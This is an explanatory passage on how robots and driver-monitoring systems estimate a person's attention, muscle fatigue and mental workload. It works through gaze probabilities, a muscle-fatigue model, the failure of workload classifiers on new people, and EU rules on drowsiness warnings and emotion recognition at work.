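A robot usually estimates attention from where a person is looking. Eye-tracking glasses or a nearby camera can measure the direction of the eyes. From farther away, a camera may detect only the direction of the head, which is a rougher guide because people can move their eyes without turning their heads.

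Suppose two bins stand 20 centimetres apart on a bench, 60 centimetres from a worker's face. A 5-degree error in gaze direction moves the estimated point of gaze by about 5 centimetres, so it is still closer to the correct bin. A 15-degree error moves it by 16 centimetres, enough for the robot to pick the wrong bin.

In a shared task, the robot mainly needs to know whether the worker has noticed what the robot is doing. It can use Bayes' rule for this, as it does for goals. Suppose people who are keeping track of the robot glance at it in 60 per cent of two-second periods, and people who are not glance at it in 10 per cent. If the robot starts at even odds, one glance raises the probability that the worker is keeping track to 86 per cent. One period without a glance lowers it to 31 per cent, and two in a row lower it to 16 per cent. The robot might then slow down, make a sound or stay out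 of the shared space.

Gaze is an imperfect sign of attention, because someone can look straight at the robot while thinking about something else, and an experienced worker may follow it by sound without looking. A glance can also be evidence of a goal, as it was for the smoothie robot. Someone who looks at a bin may want a part from it, or may be checking the gripper above it. A robot can resolve some of this ambiguity by acting and watching the response, as the car did when it nudged towards another driver's lane, but a worker may not like being tested this way.

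Attention and workload are also easy to confuse. In the space-station experiment, some people using the ordinary robots never found out which tubes were damaged, and others forgot about them. The robots could not tell which had happened from pupil size alone. Repeating the announcement could help someone who never noticed it, but might make things worse for someone who heard it and was too busy.

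### Physical fatigue

For physical fatigue, the robot can measure how hard a muscle is working and add up the effort over time. Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues (2017), in *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation*, put electrodes on two shoulder muscles of people who were sawing wood or polishing a surface with a robot arm. Their model gives each muscle a fatigue index V, from 0 to 1:

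V rises at a rate of (1 − V) A / C when A is at least 0.1

V falls at a rate of V R / C when A is below 0.1

A is the muscle's activity as a share of its maximum, and C is its capacity, measured separately for each person. R sets the speed of recovery, and the researchers fixed it at 0.5. To find C, they asked each person to hold a steady effort for as long as they could:

C = A × endurance time / 4.96

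Suppose someone can hold an effort of 0.2 for five minutes, which makes C 12.1 seconds. If they work steadily at 0.2, the index V reaches 0.3 after about 22 seconds, or 7 per cent of the time they could last. An index of 0.3 therefore does not mean that they have used 30 per cent of their endurance. If they then relax, the index halves in 17 seconds.

In the sawing task, the robot at first followed the person while learning the movement and its speed. It stayed soft while they pulled the saw towards themselves, then stiffened to pull it back. When V reached 0.3 in either muscle, the robot took over the sawing motion and the person only had to steady their end. In the polishing task, the robot learned how hard to press and then took over the pressing, while the person chose where to polish.

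| Task | Muscle activity before the robot took over | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sawing | 19.2% of maximum | 6.0% |
| Polishing | 17.2% of maximum | 4.6% |

The robot clearly saved effort, but the results come from only four men, and the fall in muscle activity does not show that the fatigue estimate, V, was right. The model calculates V from effort, so V had to fall when effort did. Testing each person's remaining strength would have checked the estimate independently. The model also counts any effort below 10 per cent of maximum as rest, so a worker who held a tool at 9 per cent for an hour would appear to recover the whole time.

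The researchers first tried a more direct sign of fatigue, a fall in the typical frequency of the muscle's electrical signal. This works when someone holds a constant effort, but it gave inconsistent results during sawing, probably because the effort changed quickly. A robot that learns from its partner should also stop learning before the partner tires, or it may copy a tired person's poor technique. Peternel and colleagues suggest giving more weight to movements recorded earlier.

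### People the model has never met

Accuracy usually falls when a program judges someone whose data it was not trained on. *fNIRSAtlas* (Mäkelä and Ruotsalo, 2026) measured this drop for fNIRS by testing the same ten programs on known people and on new ones, using 23 classification tasks drawn from public recordings of 375 people. The table gives results for linear discriminant analysis, a simple statistical method that did best on known people and nearly best on new ones.

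| What the program had to distinguish | Guessing | Known person | New person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic or rest (8 people) | 50% | 98.6% | 80.0% |
| Mental arithmetic or rest (29 people) | 50% | 84.2% | 68.4% |
| Three levels of memory load (10 people) | 33% | 48.1% | 35.5% |
| Three levels of memory load (26 people) | 33% | 49.4% | 47.9% |
| Four levels of memory load (68 people) | 25% | 25.9% | 34.5% |
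| Average of all 23 tasks | – | 64.9% | 56.8% |

In the 29-person arithmetic test, the program lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. In the four-level memory test, the advantage grew instead, probably because there were only 16 recordings per person, which gave a program trained on one person far less to learn from than one trained on dozens of others.

A robot can usually tell from the task whether its partner is working or resting, but it needs the brain signal to tell whether the work is manageable or too much. Distinguishing levels of load was hard even for people whose data the programs had trained on. Larger neural networks did not solve the problem, and the best program on new people averaged only 57.8 per cent.

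Another fNIRS study, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback (2025)*, used brain signals to estimate how well an artificial agent was performing. Models trained on one person could not do this from another person's signals. Models trained on several people improved after a little calibration with data from the new person. Aygun and colleagues and Peternel and colleagues avoided the problem by calibrating to every participant. This took extra time and, for the muscle model, required participants to work each muscle until they could not continue.

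High published accuracies may come from testing programs on the same people they were trained on. *Transforming neurophysiological data into measurable stress metric*, a study of stress in smart-factory work, split its data by sample, so the same people could appear in both training and testing. It describes its results as subject-dependent for that reason. *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, a review, describes a worse case, a dataset with only one task recording, one resting recording and one workload rating per person. A program could score well on it by identifying each person from their EEG and repeating that person's rating.

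The same review warns that when experimenters make a task harder by adding a subtask, the program may learn to detect the subtask instead of the load. This matters when the robot's partner switches tasks. *A survey of machine learning for estimating workload* found that researchers often test on new people but rarely on new tasks, and that most of the methods tested across tasks fell short of the survey's standard for accuracy. A robot that helps with assembly in the morning and packing in the afternoon needs to be tested on both new people and new tasks.

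### One signal, several causes

Even a program that works on everyone has to separate workload from other causes of the same signal. *Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration* notes that researchers use heart rate variability as a sign of workload, stress and arousal. A worker's heart rate variability may change because the assembly is difficult, the robot has come too close, or they have climbed the stairs. If the robot treats all three as overload and speeds up to take on more work, it will make things worse for a worker who was reacting to its closeness.

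Pupil size has given mixed results too. *Workplace Well-Being in Industry 5.0*, a review, describes a study in which people found eye-tracking glasses comfortable to wear, but their pupil size did not usefully indicate how much workload they perceived. Pupil size is much easier to measure in a headset where experimenters control the light than in a factory with windows.

Sensors that measure a person's burden can also add to it. Peternel and colleagues recommend measuring maximum muscle effort again whenever someone reattaches the electrodes, which would mean a calibration at the start of every shift. A robot can avoid body-worn sensors by tracking its partner's performance, but Heard and colleagues argue against relying on performance alone, because it can be hard to measure in fields such as emergency response and doesn't show which kind of help would work.

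Researchers still need labels for training, and these often come from people's own reports. In the aircraft experiment, people's ratings during overload averaged 15.2 with the adaptive system and 18.7 without it, on a scale from 6 to 30. Yet their NASA-TLX scores were almost identical, at 60.2 and 60.0. People filled in that questionnaire once, after 52 minutes that mixed easy and hard periods. Such a score cannot label a particular moment, and a program trained on it may learn how people summarise a session.

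### Driver monitoring

Drivers are the largest group of people whose attention machines estimate every day, partly because the law requires it. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires all new cars in the EU to have a drowsiness and attention warning from July 2024 and a separate distraction warning from July 2026. Drowsiness systems estimate alertness from the car's movement, typically steering corrections and lane position. Distraction systems typically use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head.

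Neither measures whether the driver understands the traffic, so a driver who is lost in thought but facing forward will usually pass as attentive. The drowsiness rules also depend on self-report, because they use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale as their reference, on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9.

As with pedestrian crossings, many warnings will be false if dangerous drowsiness is rare, for example if it occurs on 10 of every 1,000 trips.

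| Setting | Drowsy trips detected | Drowsy trips missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: detects 80%, wrongly warns on 5% of other trips | 8 | 2 | about 50 | 14% |
| Strict: detects 60%, wrongly warns on 1% of other trips | 6 | 4 | about 10 | 38% |

These rates are illustrative, but the same trade-off applies to any real system. Drivers may come to ignore a warning that is wrong six times out of seven, but the stricter setting misses twice as many drowsy trips.

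Automation also removes some of the evidence. When the car steers itself, the driver makes no steering corrections, so the car has to rely on the camera or on what the driver says.

### When the car asks a question

In conditional automation, a car drives itself but may ask the person to take over. Feng describes such a car approaching roadworks. It asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead, and the driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The glance could mean that the driver understands the scene or is only doing as asked. The reply could express trust in the car, politeness or readiness to drive.

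A glance can be weaker evidence of attention when it follows a request. In the earlier example, an unprompted glance raised the probability that the worker was keeping track from 50 to 86 per cent. Suppose that after a request, 90 per cent of attentive people look and so do 80 per cent of inattentive ones. A glance then raises the probability only to 53 per cent. A program trained on unprompted glances would still report 86 per cent, even if its camera located gaze perfectly.

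The car may recover some of the information by asking a better question, such as which lane is open, because a driver can answer that reliably only after looking properly. But answering takes time and attention while the car is still approaching the roadworks. Feng therefore argues that designers should choose the questions and the car's movements together, including what the car will do if the driver answers unclearly or not at all.

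Prompts can also change the driver's state. According to Feng, conversation with a car on a test track changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the reported analysis does not establish whether they took over driving any better. Feng proposes testing models on new ways of interacting as well as on new drivers. If a model trained with one style of prompt fails with another, it may only need its probabilities recalibrated, or it may need the history of what the car has asked.

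A robot's memory of its partner can also cause errors. A car may have a record that its driver prefers to take over early, but that preference doesn't show whether the driver is awake now.

### What an employer may measure

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals do not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, and give the example of detecting fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A muscle-based fatigue estimate like Peternel and colleagues' should therefore fall outside the ban.

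Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban, the safety exception does not cover general monitoring of stress levels at work. A program could therefore be allowed to use a heart signal to warn of fatigue but prohibited from using the same signal to monitor stress. It is unclear whether the ban covers mental workload. Effort is not obviously an emotion, but frustration is one of the six NASA-TLX scales, so a program that predicts the full score from heart data is partly predicting a feeling.

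Systems outside the ban still have to comply with data protection law. EU rules restrict the use of health data, which may well include a worker's fatigue record. An employer can rarely rely on consent, because workers may fear the consequences of refusing. National employment law can add conditions. In Germany, for instance, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that monitors workers' behaviour or performance.

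The drowsiness and distraction systems required in new cars must process data in a closed loop, delete it immediately afterwards and keep it from third parties. A robot could likewise use its estimate of a partner's state to take some of the load, then discard the estimate. Peternel and colleagues suggest that a factory could also use fatigue estimates to take workers off the production line when they reach a certain level. That could prevent injuries, but the employer would have a record of who tires fastest, and a worker whom the model fits badly could lose shifts because of its errors.
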